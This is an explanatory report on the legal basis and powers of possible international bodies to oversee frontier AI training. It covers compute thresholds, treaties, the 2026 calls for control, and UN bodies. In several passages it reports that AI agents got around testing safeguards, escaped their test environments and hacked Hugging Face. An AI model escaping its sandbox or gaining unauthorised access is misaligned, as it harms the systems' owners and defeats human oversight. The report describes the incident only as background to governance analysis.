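# The Legal Authority of International Bodies over Frontier AI Development

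## Frontier AI, binding law and the proposals of 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China, and each is subject to the law of the countries where it works. No worldwide organisation licenses or inspects the development of these models. In 2026 a group of governments, joined by the Secretary-General of the United Nations, asked for some form of international oversight. Whether an international body could lawfully exercise such oversight, including over states that do not want it, depends first on its legal basis, which is the instrument that gives it its powers.

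### Training runs and computing power

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces or improves the model, and many chips carry it out together over days or months. In the main phase, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Software compares the prediction with the real text, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly. The cycle repeats over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Further runs improve the model using human ratings or rewards for completing tasks.

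Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of the run is the total of all of them. For the main phase there is a common rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four to calculate the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is no longer a frontier model, but it is a convenient example because Meta published its figures. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who knew only the hardware could reach a similar number. A chip of the type Meta used can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second and in practice reaches perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 16,000 chips need about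 69 days for the run.

Some legislators already use these totals as thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as evaluating it and reporting serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run.

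Computing power appeals to regulators mostly because it relies on physical equipment. Anyone who has an algorithm or a dataset can easily copy it and send it abroad in minutes, but advanced chips are objects that few companies can make, so officials can count them and track their sale. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a building, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity. A developer can also estimate the FLOP of a training run before it begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists.

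Training compute, measured in FLOP, is still only a proxy for danger. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. They can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, without adding to the training total. Most proposals for international control use compute thresholds despite these flaws because the alternatives are harder to check from outside.

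### How international law comes to bind

A binding rule creates a legal duty, and a state that breaches it commits a wrong under international law. A state can lawfully ignore a recommendation, though perhaps with some political consequences. No world legislature exists to impose legal duties on states in general, and with few exceptions states take them on by consent.

They usually do so by treaty. Governments negotiate a text, sign it and in most cases ratify it, which means that they confirm their consent after whatever approval their own constitutions require. The states that have accepted a treaty in force are its parties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, parties must perform a treaty in good faith, and a treaty creates no duties for a non-party without that state's consent. (Custom, a general practice that states accept as law, can also bind, but there is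 no settled practice on training runs from which a specific rule could have grown.)

A state can also consent to decisions that have not yet been taken. By joining the United Nations, it agrees under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. That consent is the basis of its duty to carry out later decisions, even those it dislikes or that the Council took when the state had no seat. The General Assembly, in which every member has a vote, has a general power under Article 10 only to discuss and recommend. Both organs adopt resolutions, so whether a given resolution binds depends on the powers the treaty gives the organ and on the resolution's wording.

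An international body for frontier AI could therefore rest on any of three legal bases. States could write a treaty that creates the body and sets its powers. An existing organ, most obviously the General Assembly, could create one by resolution. Or the Security Council could impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace, if none of its five permanent members vetoed them.

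The next question is which powers each basis can support. A body might set rules, such as requiring certain precautions for any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. It might license training runs, so that developers need permission to start or continue them. It might inspect data centres to check how the chips are being used. It might also impose sanctions for breaches. A body can hold one of these powers without the others. Many international organisations, for example, write standards but cannot check whether anyone follows them.

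The title of a joint statement does not settle whether it binds the governments that issued it. In 1978 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered a press communiqué by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey. It held that a communiqué could be a binding agreement, depending on its actual terms and the circumstances in which it was drawn up, but that this one did not oblige the two countries to bring a dispute before the court. In 1994 it found that the minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain, were binding, although Bahrain's minister said that he had never meant to conclude a legal agreement. The documents of 2026 also need to be judged by their terms and circumstances.

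### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a one-page appeal. The official text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In the best-known case, in July, agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face, according to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI.

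The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that is "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

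Because the last request uses the verb "explore", a government could study the idea for a year, reject it, and still have done everything the signatories asked. Press accounts sometimes miss this. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), which also reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes member states as working "toward establishing" it, which is much firmer than the text. The word "mandatory" in the first request is also weaker than it looks, because testing becomes mandatory when an authority with power over a company requires it, and the leaders name no authority or law. Hindustan Times likewise reports that the document is not a binding regulation and does not create an agency, technical thresholds or a global testing regime.

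Even the institution that states are to explore would have modest powers. It would convene states and set standards, which is a form of rule-making, though standards can be voluntary. It would also "enable" verification, which might mean sending inspectors into data centres or might mean publishing methods for others to use. The leaders mention neither licences nor sanctions. Their thresholds also concern what a model can do, which a regulator can confirm only by testing a model that is at least partly trained, whereas a threshold based on training compute, measured in FLOP, could apply before training begins.

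Reports disagree about who signed. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names, none representing France. A press release issued the same day by the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission and also found no French signature. The appeal stayed open to further endorsements, so any count applies only to its date.

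The United States and China were also missing. Their absence matters most because a treaty among the states on the Finnish list would leave most frontier developers beyond its parties' reach. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, at a Security Council meeting on frontier AI, a White House adviser warned against a drift "toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

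### The Paris call

France led the second document, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". It came out of a meeting on 9 November, where President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, including the US Treasury Secretary and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, some by video link, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported from a French communiqué. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States attended but did not sign, and BetaKit noted that China, Google and Meta had not signed either.

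The Paris text is more detailed than the September appeal, and its signatories use stronger verbs. They "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They "agree to publish" the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose known risks and support independent evaluation, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

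Two passages come close to regulating training itself. In one, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model "within their control, including during training and internal use". That covers pausing a training run, but the developer controls the mechanism, and no outside body gains a right to order its use. In the other, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under the oversight of those same authorities. The duty therefore comes from national law, and there is nothing to comply with where a country has set no such standard. As for an international body, the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

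Most of the evidence suggests that the declaration is not a treaty, although it uses the words "commit" and "agree" and heads of government signed it. The presence of companies would not by itself prevent it from being one, because states can bind one another in a document that others also sign. But the declaration has no provision for ratification or entry into force. Its promises come with phrases such as "where appropriate", and governments and companies often make them together. States that mean to bind themselves also fix one authentic text before they sign it, but the published versions of this declaration differ. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, the signatories want rapid results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management; the Dutch version adds verification. Canada's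 list of signatories, which it describes as "being updated", has only six states and includes four civil society groups that the Dutch list omits.

Global News accordingly called the declaration non-binding and quoted Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa. He had no objection to the content, but he thinks earlier voluntary standards for the industry have failed and expected the declaration to fail too unless regulators followed it up. By 23 November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron put the signatories at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to get access to markets. Such a condition could matter a great deal to a company, but it would bind through the law of each country that adopted it, and the Paris text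 does not oblige any country to do so.

### The Secretary-General's request

Macron was speaking by video to an AI safety summit in Bridgetown that the UN and Barbados co-hosted. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close of the summit, he more cautiously called on states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, dpa-AFX reported.

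The Secretary-General cannot impose legal duties on states by making a request. Article 97 of the Charter makes him the organisation's chief administrative officer, and Article 99 lets him bring a threat to the peace to the attention of the Security Council, but the Council decides how to respond. States face no legal consequence if they miss the deadline he set, and he was due to leave office at the end of December, eleven months before that deadline.

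He did not specify a legal form either. He described the framework as "principles-based", which would suit a non-binding declaration at least as well as a binding treaty. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists the summit's nearer aims as comparable risk assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from incidents, without assuming one model for every country. States could do all of that without giving anyone authority over a training run. "Independent and credible oversight" is more demanding, at least if the overseers are to enter a data centre whose owner or host government objects. They would then need a right of access that the host state had accepted in a treaty or that the Security Council had imposed.

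## Founding treaties and the powers they can confer

States could give an international body the right to enter a data centre or stop a training run by writing that power into its founding treaty. International law sets very few limits on what such a treaty may contain. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, meaning a rule from which no state may depart, such as the ban on genocide. No norm of this kind protects the training of AI models. The harder part is getting the states that host frontier developers to accept the treaty, and then keeping its rules up to date as the technology changes.

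### The word "charter"

People who want a new AI agency often say that it needs a charter, but as *The Law of Treaties* points out, a treaty's title has no legal significance in itself. States have also called their treaties conventions, covenants, pacts and statutes. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the UN Charter are all treaties. Delegates signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, and it entered into force on 24 October, once the five permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it.

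A charter can also lack the legal force of a treaty. In December 2000 the EU's institutions proclaimed the Charter of Fundamental Rights as a political declaration. It became binding, with its text almost unchanged, on 1 December 2009, when the Treaty of Lisbon took effect and gave it the same legal value as the EU's treaties. A charter for an AI agency would likewise bind states if they concluded it as a treaty. If only the agency's board adopted it, the charter could organise the agency's work but would not oblige any state to let inspectors into a data centre.

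### From a draft to a binding treaty

Under the Vienna Convention, two-thirds of the states present and voting at a negotiating conference can adopt a treaty's text, unless they choose another rule. Arms control negotiators have often preferred consensus, which lets a single government hold up the draft. Voting for the text does not by itself bind a state to the treaty.

Signature usually comes next. It does not yet make the state a party, but under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it decides whether to ratify. A state that signed a treaty capping training runs and then hurried through a run far above the cap might well breach this duty, although lawyers disagree about how far the duty reaches. A signatory can end the duty by making clear that it will not become a party, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute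 of the International Criminal Court.

The state then ratifies by depositing an instrument of ratification with the official or government that keeps the treaty's records. A state that missed the signing period can usually join later by acceding, which has the same effect as ratifying.

A treaty enters into force only when the conditions in its text are met, so a state that has ratified it may not be bound immediately. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by states that host two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI, so that no country would restrain its own developers while its main rivals carried on. But the largest hosts could also keep such a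 treaty from ever taking effect by refusing to ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force thirty years later.

### Express and implied powers

Unlike a state, which can do anything that international law does not forbid, an international organisation has only the powers its members give it. Members give most of these powers expressly in the founding treaty, but the International Court of Justice has accepted that others can be implied.

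The leading case on unwritten powers is the International Court of Justice's Reparation for Injuries opinion of April 1949. Gunmen had killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem in September 1948, and the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from the responsible state. The Charter has no provision on such claims, but the Court concluded that the UN could bring one because an organisation must have those unwritten powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties". The UN sent people on dangerous missions, and the Court reasoned that they could hardly act independently if they had to rely on their home governments for protection. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for harm to itself, and by eleven to four that it could claim for harm to the victim. Judge Green Hackworth, who dissented, wanted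 a stricter test that would allow an implied power only if it was necessary for using a power the treaty expressly grants.

The Court reached the limits of this reasoning in 1996. The WHO had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. By eleven votes to three, the Court declined to answer, because a specialised agency may ask only about matters within the scope of its activities. The WHO could deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health, for instance by preparing to treat survivors. But those effects are the same whether the use is lawful or unlawful, so the WHO did not need to settle legality to do its work. The Court called this limit the principle of speciality. States create an organisation for particular purposes, and its powers extend only as far as those purposes require.

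Any existing agency that tried to license training runs would be limited by the powers its founding treaty confers. Training runs fall outside the safeguards powers of the IAEA, which looks like the most natural candidate because it already inspects sensitive facilities. Its Statute lets it apply safeguards to a state's activities "in the field of atomic energy", and a data centre does not enter that field by using electricity from a reactor. The International Telecommunication Union sets binding rules for radio frequencies, but training a model is not telecommunication, even though the chips exchange data over a network.

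The WHO has a better argument. Some future models might help people make dangerous pathogens, and preventing the spread of disease is central to the WHO's work. Under the reasoning in the 1996 opinion, this would let the WHO study the risk, warn governments and help them prepare for an outbreak. It probably would not let the WHO decide who may train a model, just as its concern with radiation injuries did not let it take up the legality of nuclear weapons. Licensing also differs from the power in the Bernadotte case, which gave the UN a way to enforce duties that states already had. A licence requirement would create a new duty to ask permission for something that states and companies can now do freely, and a court seems unlikely to find that the WHO has an implied power to impose one.

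Practice can change how members understand a treaty, so an agency might try to acquire the power gradually. The Court also considered this possibility in 1996, and held that a single contested resolution of the WHO's assembly did not establish an agreement among its members. An agency would have a better case if it issued licences and the host states complied for years without objecting, but they are unlikely to do so.

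An existing agency with a broad enough mandate could publish guidance, collect reports or draft a treaty for states to consider without amending its founding treaty. UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, for example. Before an agency could issue licences, its members would have to amend its founding treaty or write a new one. Amendment can be very slow. The IAEA's members approved a change to the size of its governing board in 1999, but a quarter of a century later it had not taken effect because too few of them had accepted it.

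### Rules made after the treaty is in force

A founding treaty can let its parties make further rules without negotiating a new treaty each time. A state consents in advance by joining, as it does with the Security Council's decisions. How much control it gives up depends on the treaty's terms, which differ a good deal across three existing systems.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can "adjust" the timetable for cutting chemicals that the treaty already controls. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notification. In practice the parties have always reached consensus, although the possibility of a vote may have helped them do so. Adding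 new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted one in Kigali in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, and the United States ratified it in 2022.

Maritime law uses tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as agreement. The 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment expressly, and a series of amendments from the late 1960s and early 1970s never entered into force. The 1974 version applies tacit acceptance to most technical rules. The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority, and the amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of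 the world's tonnage. A state that objects alone does not stop the amendment but is not bound by it.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks, bind every member that does not opt out. After the WHO's assembly adopts an amendment, members have ten months from notification to reject it. Twelve months after notification, it enters into force for every member that did not reject it, however many others did. In July 2025, the United States rejected amendments that the assembly had adopted the year before.

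AI would test these procedures because the rules depend on numbers that go out of date. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, includes prior approval of training among the controls that states might agree on, and notes that they may need to update the threshold for it periodically. Imagine a treaty with 60 parties under which nobody may start a run of more than 10^26 FLOP without a licence. Suppose that the parties chose this number because a model trained with that much computation could do serious harm, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same capability every eight months. (Epoch AI, a research organisation, published that estimate for language models in 2024, with a range of 5 to 14 months.) After m months, the computation that gives the dangerous capability is

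10^26 × 2^(−m/8) FLOP

which reaches 10^25 after about 27 months. The original threshold therefore starts to fail almost at once: after eight months, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP can produce a dangerous model and needs no licence. Suppose that a party proposes, on the day the treaty takes effect, to lower the threshold to 10^25. Once in force, the lower number would close this gap, but only until month 27, after which it would be too high as well.

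| Procedure | Shortest time from proposal to effect | Position of a party that objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Open-ended: depends on ratifications | Usually stays under the old threshold |
| Montreal adjustment | About 12 months: 6 before the meeting, 6 after notification | Must apply the new threshold |
| Health regulations opt-out | About 16 months: 4 before the assembly, 12 after notification | Stays under the old threshold if it rejects in time |
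| SOLAS tacit acceptance | About 24 months: 6 before the committee, 12 for objections, 6 more before effect | Stays under the old threshold |

These are best cases. If the proposal just misses an annual meeting and loses a year, the Montreal procedure takes 24 months, which leaves the new threshold about three months of full use. The opt-out procedure then takes 28 months and tacit acceptance 36, so under either the new threshold is already too high when it takes effect. Ordinary amendment might be quick for a few enthusiastic states, but the state that hosts the developers could take six years, as the United States did with the Kigali amendment. These comparisons also depend heavily on the assumed rate, since the tenfold fall takes about 17 months at the fast end of Epoch's range and nearly four years at the slow end.

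A fast amendment procedure is of little use if the new rule does not apply where developers work. Suppose a country with most of the world's frontier developers opposes the lower threshold. Only the Montreal procedure could oblige it to comply. Under the health model, it would reject the change, while countries with no frontier developers accepted a stricter rule that hardly affected them. Under a SOLAS model, the drafters would have to replace merchant tonnage with something like computing capacity, and a country with half the world's capacity could then block the change for everyone. Because a Montreal clause could bind host states against their will, they would probably resist it during the negotiations or demand a separate majority for themselves.

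Drafters could avoid the later vote by putting the formula into the treaty, so that the threshold fell automatically and states had to consent only once. But a formula based on eight months would become too strict if progress were slower, or too lax if it were faster, so the parties would probably still want a way to correct it. These procedures would also help little if the danger came from something else, such as the computation a finished model uses to answer each question. The parties would then need to regulate a new activity, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with hydrofluorocarbons, and the objecting state would again be bound only if it ratified the change.

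### Non-parties, withdrawal and delay

The main limit on any treaty is that it does not bind non-parties, a rule set out in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention. If a country stays out, the treaty does not prohibit its developers from training above the threshold, and developers from other countries might move their data centres there. The Bernadotte opinion does not change this, although the Court held that even non-members must recognise the UN's legal personality. Israel, which joined the UN only in May 1949, had to accept that the UN could make a claim against it, but this did not make the Charter binding on Israel.

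Parties to a treaty can still put economic pressure on states that stay out. The Montreal Protocol required its parties to stop trading in the controlled chemicals with non-parties, which gave many governments a reason to join. Baker suggests that states could deny AI chips to those outside a treaty or in breach of it. This could work well against a country that depends on imported chips, but it would put much less pressure on one that designs or manufactures them.

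States can also leave a treaty. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice and state its reasons. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and that its withdrawal would take effect the following day, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear device. Many governments doubted that it could count the days from 1993 towards the three months' notice, and the parties have never formally settled its status.

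Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's duties only for the future, so a state that had secretly trained a model above the threshold would remain responsible for that breach after leaving. But three months is a short notice period for AI training. Training Llama 3.1 would have taken about 69 days on 16,000 chips, so a government could assemble chips and data during the notice period and have a new model about five months after announcing its withdrawal. A longer notice period would give the other parties more time to respond, but it might also discourage some states from joining.

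Negotiation is also slow. Baker notes that the IAEA Statute took more than ten years from the first UN discussions. Governments can move faster after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was open for signature by 26 September and in force a month later. But that convention only obliges states to report accidents that may affect other countries. Governments would probably take longer to agree to let an outside body stop a project worth billions of dollars.

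### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

One treaty specifically about AI exists. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China. Because China took no part in the drafting, it could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party consents to inviting it.

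In November 2026 this treaty, which commentators often call the first binding treaty on AI, did not yet bind anyone as a party. It can enter into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe's list for November shows no others. That makes two of the five required ratifications, but only one of the three required from member states, because the EU is not a member. Even if three more member states ratified in December, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027, because there is a waiting period of at least three months.

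*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, draws on work by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to discuss the delay in ratifying the convention. One explanation is that ratification takes parliamentary votes, consultation between ministries and sometimes new laws. The EU could go first partly because it already had its AI Act. Another explanation is that governments like the credit they get for signing but are wary of the conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor how states apply it. The evidence does not show which explanation matters more, and two years is not unusual for a treaty. But if governments are wary of this conference, they would be far more wary of a licensing authority, since the conference can only make recommendations on interpreting and applying the convention.

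The convention's scope is narrow in the areas that matter for frontier AI. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies' AI, either by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose to take other measures. The EU will use its AI Act to apply the principles to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, object that neither the convention nor its official commentary explains what the other measures might be.

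A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which would cover most training runs. Babická and Giacomin criticise this exclusion because it allows developers to build a system without any early check on human rights. The convention does still cover testing that has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, an exception they do not discuss. The July 2026 tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face were arguably of this kind, at least if the agents could reach people's private data. The convention would still not cover the training that produced the agents.

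Even where the convention applies, it gives no international body power over a developer. Each party sets up its own independent oversight and reports to the conference within two years and periodically after that. Parties must consider whether to ban certain uses of AI, and should require testing before first use where they find it appropriate. The convention does not provide for international inspections, penalties or licences for training runs. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any party can leave without giving a reason, on about three months' notice. Parties could try to add stronger powers by amendment, but an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single refusal would also block a change to any FLOP threshold written into the convention.

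### A framework convention or one specific treaty

The Council of Europe's text is a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets out general duties and creates a conference of the parties and a secretariat. The parties then negotiate the details in protocols, which are further treaties that normally bind only the states that ratify them. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue for a new framework convention on AI that would be open to all states and avoid many of the gaps in the European one.

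Supporters of a framework treaty think that without one, the United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on model safety with light obligations, while China and countries that feel excluded form another that stresses sharing the benefits of AI. Vague common duties could bring both groups into one system, where they could fight over the details later. Supporters also argue that when a technology is new, nobody knows enough to regulate it well, and by the time they do, it may be too established to change. A framework lets states begin before they know the right rules, whereas a detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in a poor rule for decades.

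Protocols to framework conventions have often taken years to enter into force, which gives some reason to doubt this approach for AI. The UN's climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. Villalobos and Maas report similar gaps of ten and twenty-one years for two protocols to the biodiversity convention. The Montreal Protocol was a rare success, entering into force only about three months after its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who sees the choice of a framework as a sign that negotiations were already deadlocked, which would make protocols difficult to negotiate too. Without a protocol, an AI framework would probably give nobody the power to refuse a training run.

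Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid. The main treaty would set detailed duties and start verification immediately on the points where states already agree, and it would list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. It could also make market access depend on compliance. This is a sensible fix, but it requires enough agreement at the start. They mention, among other possible prohibitions, a ban on highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. By 2026 companies were selling agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so states would now have to agree on how much planning is acceptable, and perhaps on withdrawing products that people already use.

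The alternative to a framework treaty is a treaty on a single activity, such as training runs above a threshold. Most treaties against weapons of mass destruction are of this kind, and Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that these treaties tend to have stronger verification systems. A short treaty with few parties is also quicker to negotiate, which is why Baker sees strong reasons for starting with a "minimally viable international agreement". If the treaty contains an adjustment clause like the one in the Montreal Protocol, its parties can change a threshold in about a year, which weakens the argument that a framework is needed to avoid fixing a bad number. For a body meant to license training runs, the specific treaty seems the better choice, because governments could not conclude it without granting that power from the start. A framework makes more sense for problems on which governments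 do not yet know what they want to require.

A treaty with few parties would give most of the world no say, although its people would share the risks. Baker would have the first parties open the treaty to every state and commit themselves to a global version. His precedent is the chemical weapons agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1990, three years before the worldwide Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. The precedent is imperfect because the 1990 agreement never entered into force, but it did involve the two countries with by far the largest stockpiles. The corresponding pair for frontier AI is the United States and China, and Baker himself thought in 2024 that their traditional reluctance to accept limits on sovereignty or national security made an early binding agreement unlikely.

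## Bodies created by resolution

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty can still create an international body by resolution. Resolutions do not need ratification, and in the UN General Assembly a majority can adopt one over the objections of the United States or China. But the new body gets no more authority over states than its creator has, and the General Assembly has very little.

### What the General Assembly can do

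Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter let the General Assembly discuss issues and make recommendations. Article 10 covers any matter within the Charter's scope. Article 11 lets the Assembly consider general principles of cooperation on peace and disarmament, but requires it to refer any question that needs "action" to the Security Council. The International Court of Justice interpreted "action" in this article as coercive action in its 1962 Certain Expenses opinion. Article 12 restricts recommendations on a dispute that the Council is already handling. Articles 13 and 14 let the Assembly initiate studies, encourage the development of international law and recommend ways to settle a situation peacefully. The Assembly could therefore recommend, but not require, that states license every training run above 10^26 FLOP.

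The main exception is the UN's budget. Under Article 17 the Assembly approves it and divides the expenses among the members, who must pay their shares. The 1962 opinion, by nine votes to five, extended this duty to peacekeeping missions that France and the Soviet Union had refused to fund. If a two-thirds majority voted to fund an AI body from the regular budget, the United States and China would together owe about 42% of its cost, even if both voted against it.

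Under Article 19, a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. Small countries take this seriously, and Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below the limit by 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. But when the Soviet Union passed the limit in 1964, the members avoided applying the rule to it by going without formal votes for most of a session.

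Article 22 lets the Assembly set up subsidiary bodies that it considers necessary for "the performance of its functions". The Assembly created a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution, in January 1946. Such a body works within the Assembly's own functions, which do not include giving orders to states, because states promised in Article 25 to carry out only the Security Council's decisions. If the Assembly told a new AI agency to inspect data centres, a host state could refuse the inspectors, just as it could refuse the Assembly.

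The Assembly can create a tribunal whose decisions bind the Assembly itself, as a 1954 case shows. It had set up a tribunal for disputes between the UN and its staff, and the tribunal awarded compensation to American employees whom the Secretary-General had dismissed. The Court concluded, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly could not refuse to pay. Although the Assembly is not a court, it could create this one because the Charter expressly lets it regulate the UN's staff, and the awards bound the UN as an employer. By the same reasoning, the Assembly could probably let an AI body decide which models UN offices may use, but that would give the body no authority over a national government or a private developer.

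### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly established two AI bodies on 26 August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Both deal only with non-military AI.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They synthesise existing research in one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Governments, companies, researchers and others meet at the Dialogue once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs write a summary of each meeting.

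The resolution uses the word "requires" only for candidates for the Panel, who must disclose conflicts of interest and commit to taking part in its work. It "encourages" states and companies to give money, and asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support from existing resources. Neither body can require a developer to hand over test results, report an incident or let an expert examine an unreleased model. The Panel therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to publish and what outside researchers can find out.

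This is a handicap for a panel meant to give early warning. Its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covered seven areas, from the progress of AI science to human rights, and warned that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The resolution gives the Panel no way to get that evidence sooner. A fuller report should follow in 2027, but the Panel's role will remain scientific, as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes. The Panel can still persuade governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political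 legitimacy.

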